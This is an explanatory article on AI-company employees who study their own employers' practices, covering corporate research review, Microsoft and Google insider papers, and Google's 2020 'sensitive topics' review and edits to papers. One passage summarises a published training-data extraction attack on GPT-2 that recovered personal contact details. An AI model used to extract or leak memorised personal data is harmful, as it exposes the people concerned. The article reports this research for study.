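# Employee-researchers who publish studies of their own employers' AI practices

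## What insider studies are and how companies approve them

An insider study is a study of a company's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, staff or procedures in which at least one author works for that company. These employees interview their colleagues, test the company's systems or reconstruct its failures, and write up the results. Some of what the public knows about how AI companies work comes from this research. Outsiders can probe a released product, but they cannot watch the company make it, and companies keep much of the important information about their systems private, including training data, internal test results and staff arguments over whether a product is ready.

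Many insider studies belong to responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI systems. Most technology companies' active involvement in RAI dates to 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how practitioners do this work.

Insider studies come in three kinds, which rely on different evidence. When researchers study their colleagues' work, they interview or survey other employees, so their evidence is limited to what those people were willing to say. In an audit, researchers test a system that the company built, usually with access to code or data that outsiders lack. Twitter's staff audited the algorithm that cropped users' pictures in 2021. In an incident investigation, researchers start from something that has gone wrong and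 use logs and records to find out how it happened.

Outsiders can check some of this work more easily than the rest. Twitter released its cropping code so anyone could run it, but nobody can rerun a confidential interview. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners increasingly log model failures and user complaints in internal databases, but that the AI field has nothing like the structured incident reviews of other safety-critical industries. Outsiders who want to know how a failure happened mostly depend on what the company discloses.

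### Who counts as an insider

The usual terms for a researcher's distance from a company come from auditing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who check algorithmic systems for bias and other faults, sorts audits by who carries them out. Internal teams carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and independent people who have no contract with the company carry out third-party audits. *In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024), an account of five years of research on and inside technology companies, applies the same terms to researchers in general. First-party researchers are employees of the company under study, second-party researchers are contractors or collaborators who have signed its non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and third-party researchers are independent outsiders.

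Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, whose job was to examine Twitter's own algorithms, was a first party. Wilson and Mislove were a second party when they worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. They read its code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. ProPublica, a group of investigative journalists, was a third party when it analysed the risk scores that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. It found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants.

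The pymetrics audit also shows how easily a study can be mislabeled. The company marketed it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many members of FAccT, the academic conference that had accepted the paper, objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the definition above, the paper is an insider study because pymetrics employees are among its authors, even though contractors carried out the audit. Readers who want to know how independent a paper is therefore have to check who each author is and who paid for the study.

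HireVue, another screening company, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and the company required anyone who wanted to read the final report to sign an NDA. Deng and colleagues argue that evaluations a company funds or commissions are "not truly independent", because the company chooses which assessments to run and controls the terms.

Employees usually have the best access and, at least in theory, are well placed to get the problems they find fixed. But *Who Audits the Auditors?* also reports that companies typically don't disclose the results of first-party audits, and that outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone acted on the recommendations. Amazon is one of the occasional exceptions. It made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Published insider studies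 are therefore only part of the internal work companies do, and outsiders don't know how much more there is.

### Studying the place where one works

The question of whether people can do good research on their own organisation is much older than the AI industry. Brannick and Coghlan (2007), in *In Defense of Being "Native"*, define insider research as research by full members of an organisation "in and on their own organizations". They discuss it under four headings: access to people and material; preunderstanding, meaning what the researcher knows before the study; role duality, meaning being both a colleague and a researcher; and managing organisational politics. They consider three research traditions (positivism, hermeneutics and action research) and conclude that membership of the organisation is not an inherent problem in any of them.

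Mercer (2007) is more ambivalent and much more concrete in *The challenges of insider research in educational institutions*. She spent four years studying how two colleges in the Middle East appraised their teachers while she was teaching at both. Access was easy because she didn't have to travel and could schedule interviews flexibly. But her contract kept her on site eight hours a day, five days a week, and she found it hard to stop observing while she was at work.

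Employee-researchers know the context and can judge where a line of questioning will lead, but this familiarity may also keep them from asking obvious questions or lead them to assume that everyone shares their views. Colleagues leave out things they assume the researcher already knows, which makes the data less detailed.

The double role is the hardest of these to assess because the writers Mercer reviews disagree about its effect. Some hold that people speak more frankly to a colleague they trust. Others think that people hold back from a colleague who might judge them, and would rather confide in a stranger outside the organisation's hierarchy. Mercer had aired her opinions on appraisal freely at the first college for 18 months before she began her study there, but at the second she deliberately kept quiet about the subject. When the second college made teachers redundant partway through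 the study, she felt more like an insider. She ends up treating "insider" and "outsider" as two ends of a scale, along which a researcher can move even within one interview.

Insiders probably have a larger advantage at AI companies than elsewhere, because outsiders struggle to get workers there to talk. Scheuerman tried to recruit tech workers through social media and failed. Even once he had contacts, he needed about a year to find participants for a single study. Some people who had agreed to talk withdrew over legal worries when their companies were in the news. One worker passed on a colleague's rule of thumb that workers could discuss anything the company had already published, but had to keep everything else abstract unless the researcher signed an NDA. On one project Scheuerman had a company email address, which he found helped people trust him. An employee already has such an address,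 and can usually hear details that an outsider would have to sign an NDA to hear.

These employees have a very different audience from the insiders in the methods literature, who write for a university. Brannick and Coghlan write about academic research, and Mercer mainly has in mind part-time students who study their own school or college. A researcher at an AI company writes first for the organisation under study, which also decides whether anyone else can read the result.

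### How a company approves a study

Companies exercise this control before the research starts and again before the results come out. Strictly speaking, pre-publication review is only the second check, in which the company examines a manuscript before its authors may submit or release it. The first check matters as much because it determines which manuscripts get written.

Facebook published a fairly detailed description of its early review process in *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016). According to Jackman, every new employee learned the company's rules on data access and privacy, and anyone who did research also attended a course on the review programme. An employee with an idea took it to a research lead, a specialist in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could approve routine product tests, such as changing a button's colour. Proposals about particular groups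 of people or deeply personal subjects went on to a group of five with experience in research, ethics, law and policy, who could consult other experts inside or outside the company. These studies could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits, including any to Facebook, were clear and that someone had dealt with the possible harms. Jackman mentions no separate step for the finished paper.

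Scheuerman describes three reviews that companies apply to both employees and outside collaborators. The reviews' names and boundaries vary by company, and he gives no fixed order for them.

Legal review checks that the research complies with the law and with the company's internal policy. It can rule out studying an entire group of people before researchers collect any data. Scheuerman wanted to interview data annotators, the workers who label the examples from which AI systems learn, and his contacts at a large technology company asked its data teams and lawyers how to reach them. They learned that the annotators' contracts barred all researchers, including the company's own, from contacting annotators individually or recording attributes such as race and gender. The company would have had to renegotiate those contracts to allow the study.

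Ethics review checks the research against ethical standards, much as a university's institutional review board (IRB) does when a study involves human subjects. But Scheuerman writes that company reviews often ban research on an entire group or the collection of an entire type of data, which an IRB does not do.

Communications reviewers check that a publication breaches no NDA, gives away no trade secret and does not "paint the company in a bad light". An author can often satisfy the first two checks by deleting a figure or disguising a product. But if the finding itself makes the company look bad, rewording can't satisfy the third without changing the finding. Scheuerman recommends that reviewers concentrate on hiding the company's identity and protecting its intellectual property, and leave topics and critical findings alone. He adds that ethics review can double as communications review,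 so the name of a stage doesn't reliably indicate what its reviewers do. Some companies have added further stages, such as the "sensitive topics" review that Google introduced in 2020.

A company can change a study at the design stage. Scheuerman joined an industry team that was exploring whether it could measure how harmful online content is. The team wanted to know how content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, react to the material they screen, so it planned laboratory sessions to record their physiological responses. The company that was to provide the moderators refused. It worried that just knowing certain things might expose it to legal liability, and that a leak would be especially damaging while moderators' wellbeing was in the news. The team switched to interviews, surveys and card-sorting exercises, and the company approved the new design.

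The replacement study may well have been good research, but it measured what moderators say about harmful content, while the original would have recorded what the content does to their bodies. Interviews are such a common method that readers would have no reason to suspect the company had refused a different study unless the authors mentioned it. Besides worrying about publication, the company did not want the information to exist at all.

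Delay is harder to document, but it can arise at each review, when authors wait for someone else to sign off. A paper that misses an annual conference's deadline may be delayed by a year. Collaborators also risk losing access to the data while they wait. Scheuerman did one project under an NDA and later published it with the permission and guidance of the company's internal team, but the company eventually revoked his access to the data. He advises others in that position to write up their work quickly.

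A company can also block publication of a finished study. Scheuerman did a study for one company on how much people think identity characteristics matter in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He calls the study interesting and novel, but he had no permission to publish it, and his colleagues at the company had no incentive to help.

The company may have suppressed the study, but Scheuerman does not say so. He names neither the company nor the findings, and he tells the story as a warning to settle terms before starting work. Selective publication means releasing some finished studies and withholding others because of what they found. Showing that it happened here would require evidence that the company would have allowed a more flattering result to be published. The study may also have stayed private because the agreement never included permission to publish and nobody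 stood to gain by asking for it. The public has no paper and knows of the study only because Scheuerman mentioned it in an article about methods.

Employees have less freedom than he did. He notes that researchers in temporary roles can sometimes get around corporate procedures, while full-time staff often have to take their work to a review board. Contracts also limit employees through NDAs and sometimes non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company whether or not it reveals a secret. Incentives further reduce the number of studies that reach review. Scheuerman found that even people in the more academic research jobs could not set their own agendas, and their work had to serve a product or company goal. Researchers may also never propose studies they expect reviewers to refuse.

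The evidence for all this is fairly narrow. Scheuerman spoke with 86 tech workers and logged more than 400 hours of interviews and observation, but his accounts of review come from his own time as a collaborator inside companies. He doesn't cover the particular difficulties of full-time employees, and he lists a proper study of compliance review as future work.

### How much of this research exists

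The closest thing to a count is a review that Deng and colleagues published in August 2026. They found 161 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that used interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods to study how industry practitioners do responsible AI work. The number of papers per year grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

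About 20% of the papers, or roughly 32, have at least one author with an industry affiliation, and 87% have at least one from academia. These percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 7% of the papers must have both.

The 20% measures industry affiliation, not the share of insider studies. An affiliation shows who employs an author but not whose practices the paper describes. A researcher at one company can interview engineers at ten others, and the paper would count towards the 20% without being an insider study. The number of insider studies among the 161 could therefore be far below 32. Affiliations can also fail to show insider work. Scheuerman's own paper lists only the University of Colorado Boulder as his affiliation, though it draws partly on work he did under contract to companies. Deng and colleagues have compiled a database of the papers and encourage others to analyse it,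 and it could be used to count how many authors studied their own employer.

The total also leaves out most audits of systems and most investigations of incidents, two of the three kinds of insider study, because Deng and colleagues excluded papers that did not gather evidence from human participants. They also required peer review, so a report that a company posts on its own website does not count, however detailed.

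The review is itself partly insider work, since five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company with RAI teams like those the literature describes. All nine had already published papers that met the review's criteria, and the search began from 45 papers they already knew. They acknowledge that their synthesis inherits the limits of the studies it draws on, including those that come from the researchers' positions and funding.

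The literature is still not flattering to industry. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. But 87% of the papers have at least one academic author, so they are weak evidence about what employees can publish on their own employers.

Most of the studies deal with predictive or traditional machine learning. Generative AI, which produces text and images, now attracts the most public interest but is covered least. Deng and colleagues could not say whether the findings apply to it, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose working practices researchers should study next.

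## Microsoft researchers interview their own colleagues, 2025

People who push for responsible AI inside a technology company spend much of their time persuading colleagues who have other priorities. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 of these people about how they do this. Passi and Vorvoreanu work at Microsoft, and Duran worked with them while studying for a doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Sixteen of the interviewees also worked at Microsoft.

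All 22 interviewees described themselves as advocates for responsible AI. Eight had it in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight brought it up when an issue arose in their ordinary work. Ten of the 22 worked in product management, and the rest were mostly designers, researchers and engineers.

### How the study worked

The researchers found participants through discussion groups, email lists and referrals from earlier interviewees. They interviewed 16 colleagues first, then six people from elsewhere towards the end, to check whether the colleagues' experiences were specific to one company. This check is slightly limited because two of the six worked at technology-related non-profits, which leaves four from comparable companies.

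The researchers began each interview with an unrecorded conversation in which they explained the study, addressed worries about confidentiality, and described tensions over responsible AI as inevitable and productive. They started the video recording only when the interviewee was ready. They then asked for examples of advocacy and push-back, advice for other advocates, and ways to keep up one's energy. The interviews averaged 54 minutes and produced about 20 hours of recordings.

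The unrecorded opening probably put people at ease, and it's hard to see how the researchers could have studied this topic without something similar. But interviewees also learned from it, before the first recorded question, how the researchers saw conflict over RAI. Nobody can now check how much that affected their answers.

The researchers coded the transcripts, meaning they labelled passages by topic and then grouped the labels. Passi led the first round, which identified 21 strategies from 184 excerpts in which people described their advocacy. Passi and Duran then merged these into 14. Duran led a second round that sorted the obstacles people described into five challenges and linked each strategy to one of them.

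Duran and colleagues report that about halfway through the interviews they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. By then they had probably spoken only to people at their own company. The six outsiders could confirm the themes but were interviewed too late to shape them much.

### What the advocates described

Two of the challenges concern whether RAI matters, and the other three concern how to do it once people agree that it does.

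| Challenge | Strategies the advocates used |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about RAI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use real and often alarming examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| Colleagues can't see how RAI applies to their case | Show its business value; point to existing policies and practices; appeal to things people already care about, such as privacy |
| Product teams see advocates as opponents | Adopt the tone of a partner; stress shared goals; avoid RAI vocabulary; talk through future scenarios |
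| Nobody is sure whether a product raises a concern | Bring in people with different expertise; present the issue in a short, concrete format |
| Nobody is sure how to address a concern | Accept small wins and compromises; rely on personal networks |

Many of these strategies present RAI as something else. One interviewee showed executives a table of 50 rows, all marked red, in a "crawl-walk-run" format that they already used to judge progress. When the executives saw that everything was still at the crawling stage, they asked how to reach the walking stage, and the interviewee could then tell them how many people and how much time that would take. Another told a product team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was already an RAI measure. A third avoided the term RAI with product teams and talked about good design for users.

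The advocates for responsible AI (RAI) had reason to be careful. One had overheard a colleague warn that "the RAI people will not be happy" with a plan, and wondered how the two sides could stop hiding from each other. Another had worked with managers on a presentation arguing that customers cared about RAI, but the executive who heard it took it as an accusation that the technology was racist and kept returning to the point. A third advocate's boss wanted to know how much carbon proposed research would remove, which the advocate called "an impossible ask".

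One interviewee told the researchers that "making resource requests and getting shut down over and over again is taxing." Others complained that leaders said they loved RAI but left it out of the company's formal objectives, so nobody got credit for it. Some had started to avoid colleagues who didn't care about RAI, because they had limited time and found those conversations draining.

The harshest remark in the paper is about top executives: "I don't think C-suite gives a fuck, like, at all". Duran and colleagues add that this needs to change, "whether perception or reality". They conclude that the success of responsible AI still depends largely on advocates, even in companies with formal policies, and that advocates can't sustain their work unless companies recognise and reward it.

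The 14 strategies are what advocates say they do and, in some cases, what they say works. The researchers did not measure whether any strategy changed a product, and they leave that question to future research. They recruited only advocates, so the engineers and executives who resisted appear only in the advocates' accounts.

### Do colleagues speak more freely to insiders?

Duran and colleagues attribute the candour of their interviews to their position inside the company. They write that corporate employees hesitate to talk about "unreasonable" colleagues or leaders who don't care, particularly with people from other companies. The 16 employees they interviewed knew the research group's reputation, which the researchers believe made them willing to talk about difficult subjects.

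It's a plausible claim, given the legal worries that keep tech workers from talking to outsiders. The published quotations aren't guarded either.

The interviews with the six outsiders provide a rough test of the claim, though, and give it little support. The outsiders had no such history with the interviewers, yet they voiced concerns that Duran and colleagues call "eerily similar". If rapport had made the interviewers' coworkers much franker, the outsiders should have held more back. The authors read the similarity as a sign that their themes were complete, but it could equally mean that rapport mattered less than they think.

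The claim could still be true. The six came through referrals, so someone they trusted may have vouched for the interviewers. People can also raise the same themes but reveal very different amounts about each. Comparing the two groups' answers would help settle the matter, but the authors merged them.

Vorvoreanu, one of the interviewers, is an advocate for responsible AI, and Microsoft has listed her as a director at Aether, its AI ethics initiative. In *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (2026), an interview published by Global Innovation Exchange, the University of Washington institute where she teaches, she says she doubts on some days that the fight for responsible AI can succeed, but calls it "a fight worth fighting".

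An advocate who thinks that executives don't care would find it easy to tell the interviewer so, but someone who had come to believe that RAI reviews waste product teams' time might find that harder to say. An interviewer's rapport with one side of an argument makes people on that side talk more, but it may also discourage them from voicing doubts about the cause they share with her.

Interviewees also have to consider that the paper may be read by a manager at their company, who is more likely than a stranger to recognise them from an anecdote. Many asked the researchers to conceal their employer, their formal role and details of their work. Concealing the employer does little to protect them from their own managers, who know where the authors work. Being vague about their roles probably protects them more. Interviewees who still feared being recognised had a reason to hold back even if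 they trusted the interviewer, and Duran and colleagues acknowledge that people may have left out topics and individuals.

Writers on insider research disagree about whether people confide more in colleagues or in strangers, and these considerations don't resolve the disagreement. The evidence in this case shows at most that 16 employees were willing to criticise their company to colleagues known to share their concerns.

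### What the paper withholds

Duran and colleagues never name the company, but it is easy to identify. They write that two of them work there, and the first page lists Microsoft as the affiliation of Passi and Vorvoreanu. On a personal website, Duran describes working with Aether at Microsoft on employee advocacy for responsible AI. Microsoft's research site also lists *RAI Advocacy*.

Duran and colleagues also report interviewees' jobs only as totals, which is a sensible precaution. They present the findings from the 16 colleagues and the six outsiders together, since the two groups said similar things. This is a more serious omission, because readers can't tell which quotations describe Microsoft.

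The remark about the C-suite is the most striking example. Nearly every other quotation carries a participant number, but this one has none. Since 16 of the 22 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the speaker was more likely than not talking about its executives, but may have meant another company's. The ambiguity protects the speaker, and it also makes the remark hard to hold against Microsoft. Nothing suggests that the authors intended the second effect, and they give a reasonable explanation for pooling the answers.

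The authors don't state whether Microsoft reviewed or approved the manuscript. In their ethics statement, they call themselves "an internal research team at a large technology company" and report approval from an institutional review board, without saying whose board it was. That approval doesn't cover publication, and Microsoft may have reviewed the manuscript thoroughly, lightly, or not at all before it was published.

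There is no conflict-of-interest statement either. One would have been useful, because Passi and Vorvoreanu have interests that could bias them in opposite directions. They work for a company whose leaders their interviewees criticise, which might incline them to soften the findings. They also do RAI research for a living, and they recommend that companies invest more in RAI and increase their "RAI maturity", citing a maturity model that both of them helped to write.

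The authors list as limitations that interviewees may misremember events or present themselves favourably, and that the findings may date quickly. The political climate in the United States favoured RAI when they collected their data, and they expect that advocacy may look different now, especially "in companies eager to align with the political currents du jour". They don't list their employment at the company as a limitation, and earlier in the paper they present it as an advantage.

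### Comparison with a mostly academic team

Two years earlier, a team based mainly at Stanford University had studied many of the same issues. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, 21 with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies and four with machine learning staff outside that field. Ali conducted every interview. In 2022, the team also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars about AI ethics, rather than people at work.

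The four authors included academics and a Google researcher, Andrew Smart, as the paper's affiliations and Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) both confirm. (HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, helped fund the work.) Ali and colleagues disguised the companies' names, so readers can't tell whether any interviewees worked at Google. If any did, this was also an insider study, at least in part.

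Recruitment was much harder for Ali, whose team contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited NDAs or advice from their company's lawyers, and four interviewees refused to be recorded. Duran and colleagues don't report how many people turned them down, but the length of their recordings suggests that all 22 interviewees agreed to appear on video. This contrast is probably better evidence for the insiders' advantage than anything Duran and colleagues say about rapport, but it concerns only who agrees to an interview and doesn't show that people speak more frankly to insiders.

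Ali and colleagues describe three obstacles to ethics work. Product launches take priority, so teams resist anything that might delay them. Companies reward staff for improving metrics, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships ethics workers depend on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

Much of this agrees with what the Microsoft researchers heard. Ali's interviewees also lacked support from leaders and relied on persuasion. One of them very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product", almost exactly as one of Duran's interviewees did. Duran's study was not independent of Ali's, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Duran and colleagues cite Ali's paper repeatedly, and they defined their five challenges using existing research as well as their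 own interviews.

The papers differ most on what can happen to people who speak up. Ali and colleagues write about danger to careers. One interviewee had started a company's AI ethics work and then left, expecting to end up as a whistleblower with "no protections in place". Many others mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines, as evidence of the risk to people from marginalised backgrounds. In the Microsoft paper, Duran and colleagues mainly describe exhaustion, frustration and damaged self-esteem. They mention possible harm to interviewees' professional reputations as a reason for confidentiality, but don't discuss retaliation or whistleblowing.

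The recommendations differ accordingly. Duran and colleagues want companies to recognise advocates' work, support communities of advocates and train other staff. Ali and colleagues also want more institutional support, but they add whistleblower protection and caution against relying on individuals where collective action and structural reform are needed.

The insiders' findings are milder than those in Ali's paper about the risks of advocacy, but not about executives. The closest thing in Ali's paper to the C-suite remark is a former engineer's much more polite complaint that people at the top have no incentive to help.

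The studies varied in too many other ways for the difference to be attributed to Microsoft's influence. Ali told interviewees that the research was about barriers to ethics work, while Duran and colleagues asked for examples, tactics and advice, and people tend to answer the question they are asked. Ali's sample also included people who had left their companies, who could explain why they quit and had less to lose by doing so. The 16 colleagues in the Microsoft study all still worked there. The interviews may also have covered different companies and different years.

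Two studies are enough to show that a paper by employees may severely criticize leaders and that an academic paper may discuss risks the employees' paper omits, but not that insiders generally produce milder findings. Testing that would require an inside team and an outside team to ask similar employees of one company the same questions. Someone would also have to compare the inside team's first draft with the version the company let it publish.

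### Google employees on disability and AI

Another 2025 paper, *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* by Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, shows that insiders can criticise a company's procedures in some detail. The researchers interviewed 25 people who build or check generative AI products at "a large software company" about how that work takes account of people with disabilities.

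The authors write that all six of them were researchers at the company. They don't name it, but five give Google or Google Research as their affiliation. Moharana's is Carnegie Mellon University, so readers couldn't tell from the affiliation alone that Moharana was also a researcher at the company.

Eighty-one people completed the Google researchers' screening form, and the researchers chose 25 to cover a range of jobs, products and backgrounds. Each interviewee received the equivalent of a $60 gift card. The large contrast with Ali's 150 approaches can't be attributed to insider access alone, because accessibility is also a safer subject than whether executives care about ethics.

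Their access also gave them internal documents and information about training data. One data scientist shared an internal document used in RAI reviews and pointed out that its safety section had few examples about disability. A research engineer had noticed that a very early version of a model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy when it depicted disability, and had traced the problem to specific training data. The engineer never tried to fix it, because changing the data was complicated. An outside tester could at best have spotted the pattern in the model's output and guessed at the cause.

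The main finding is that responsibility for disability issues was not clearly divided between two review systems. The company had long-standing accessibility guidelines, written for conventional apps and websites, and newer RAI guidelines that were still changing during the interviews. A missing caption clearly belonged under accessibility, but staff were often unsure whether RAI covered a model that drew disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs, and there was generally no procedure for deciding.

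RAI reviewers concentrated on groups other than disabled people. A safety analyst told the researchers that testers looked at gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". Another analyst described a case in which the two sets of rules conflicted. A team wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, but RAI policy required a filter that blocked descriptions of explicit content, even where sighted users could see the image. This analyst thought the team should go against the policy.

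Interviewees also blamed reorganisations and layoffs for the loss of the experts they used to consult. Because nobody had the job of checking, one manager's team discovered late that its voice product lacked the captions the company's rules required. The manager had previously spent six months as the team's unofficial accessibility lead before the company found more resources for the work.

In some ways these criticisms are more damaging than those in the Microsoft paper. They concern identifiable procedures at one company, and the authors interviewed no outsiders whose employers might share the blame. The authors replaced product names with generic labels, and they usually spoke to only one member of a team, so they couldn't check one person's account against another's. But they published a table of each interviewee's role and time in that role, which Duran's interviewees had been too worried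 to allow.

Moharana and colleagues also disclose more about approval. They got their interview protocol approved through the company's research review process, but they don't say whether the company also reviewed the manuscript.

One interviewee, a user-experience researcher, had a much worse experience getting research approved at the company. Several years earlier, the researcher had wanted to study how well internal IT support served people who use assistive technology. The approval process took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities by the time it ended, and the study never happened. Moharana and colleagues attribute such delays to legal and review procedures meant to protect employees and outside participants, including disabled people.

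## Google and the paper it asked its researchers to withdraw, 2020

Many of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed brought up Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper that Google had told her to withdraw. In January of that year, she and seven other Google employees had published a paper with Google's name on it about how companies should audit their own AI.

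### An audit of an invented company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure that a company's own staff can use to check an AI product before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led the company's Ethical AI team. Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, of which Google is a partner.

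They argue for internal audits because employees have better access and can object while there is still time to change the product.

The procedure has five stages:

- **Scoping:** auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm.
- **Mapping:** they identify everyone involved in building it and start a list of ways it could fail.
- **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents the product team should have written, such as a description of the training data.
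- **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers.

The paper demonstrates all this on Company X, a consultancy it describes as hypothetical, and two invented clients. One client wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The audits never happened, but some of the background is real, including a public dataset of celebrity faces and published studies of actual child-abuse screening tools.

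Company X is invented, so it can't refuse to hand over documents, and its staff have no launch date to protect. Raji and colleagues mention that documentation is sometimes scattered or missing and that auditors may have to write it themselves, but they don't report how often that happens at Google or how product teams react. The outcomes are also hypothetical. The company "could be confident" about approving the smile detector after some changes, and the child-abuse project "may be stalled or even cancelled". From a real audit, readers could have learned how large the errors were, what the auditors asked for, and what management refused to do.

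The authors also published a longer worked example for the photo booths, with templates for most of the documents. They left out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history and summary report, which in a real audit would contain most of the evidence about the company's behaviour. The paper usefully describes how to organise an audit, but it gives no evidence that such an audit works or that Google ever carried one out. It isn't strictly an insider study, because it doesn't study any company.

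None of this means that Google refused to let them use a real case, since invented examples are common in papers about methods. The authors acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that their audits could become "acts of reputation management".

One small internal audit by Google's Ethical AI team led to a change in Gmail. Simonite's (2021) *Wired* article, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes how the team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member had a quiet chat with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns.

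Mitchell's first paper at Google was about making smile detection work for people of different races and genders. According to Simonite, she chose smiles partly because of their positive associations. She still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers. Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, had been delayed for months while managers debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by software.

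### The "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google turned this caution into a procedure. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the Reuters article *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, published on 23 December 2020 and based on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Three current employees told Reuters that the procedure began in June.

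Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, and categorizing people by race, gender or political affiliation. The full list had dozens of topics, including China, Iran, Israel, Covid-19, the oil industry, religion, insurance, home security, location data, telecoms, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend web content, and bias in Google's own services.

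Some of these topics plainly concern diplomacy or business. Bias in Google's services matters most for insider research because it covers much of what an employee would want to audit. Google explained on an internal webpage that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Eight current and former employees said the new procedure was in addition to Google's standard review.

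Reuters also found that, for at least three papers, Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. It's not clear whether all of these requests came through the new procedure, since managers could also intervene late in the ordinary review.

One of the three papers was about recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees. Shortly before publication in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges". That could be ordinary editorial advice, but a researcher later told the reviewers that the authors had also removed all references to Google products. A draft that Reuters saw had mentioned YouTube and raised "concerns" about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation.

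The finished paper is *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021, the date of a revised version). Reuters reported that the 2020 version instead described recommenders as able to promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The sentence in the 2021 version is less positive. It lists these as goals that earlier researchers had proposed, along with reducing addiction and polarisation. This implies that recommenders often fall short of them, though the sentence still replaces a list of harms with a list of aims.

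The omission of YouTube matters more. Stray and colleagues survey how large companies have altered their recommender systems, with examples from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Yahoo. Readers had no way of knowing that an earlier draft had mentioned YouTube.

Readers of the 2020 version couldn't tell that Google employees had helped write it. The 2021 version lists two additional authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, with a note that earlier versions withheld their names "by determination of their employer". The note doesn't name the employer, but Reuters had already reported that the paper omitted credit to Google researchers. The remaining authors came from the Partnership on AI and the University of California, Berkeley, so the 2020 version looked like the work of independent outsiders.

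The evidence about another of the three, a paper on AI for understanding a foreign language, is thinner. A single unnamed source told Reuters that the authors had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to. In the published version, the authors mention using Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, having to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader could probably infer that Google Translate made the mistakes.

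The best-documented case is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). Large language models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The paper showed that anyone who can query such a model may be able to recover passages of its training text. The researchers picked out 1,800 suspicious passages from the output of GPT-2, a model made by OpenAI, and found that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of its training data. One contained a person's name, address, email address and phone number.

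Four of the twelve authors worked at Google, and the model they attacked belonged to another company, but Google's reviewers still examined the paper closely. One employee called the process a "long-haul" of more than 100 emails. The authors removed draft passages describing how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

In February 2021 Carlini sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he wrote that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said the authors also had to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted material. Google denied that its lawyers were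 trying to control the tone. It said it had no objection to the topics and had edited thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

That explanation fits some of the edits better than others. "Breach" has a legal meaning, and researchers can easily get copyright law wrong. But "dangers" isn't a legal term, and deleting the name of a Google product doesn't correct any legal language.

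The edits may not have lasted. In a June 2021 version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues write "Worryingly" in the abstract, describe one result as "obviously-sensitive", and point out that Gmail's autocomplete model learned from private messages. Either they later restored such wording or the lawyers never removed all of it. Comparing this version with the December 2020 text would show which.

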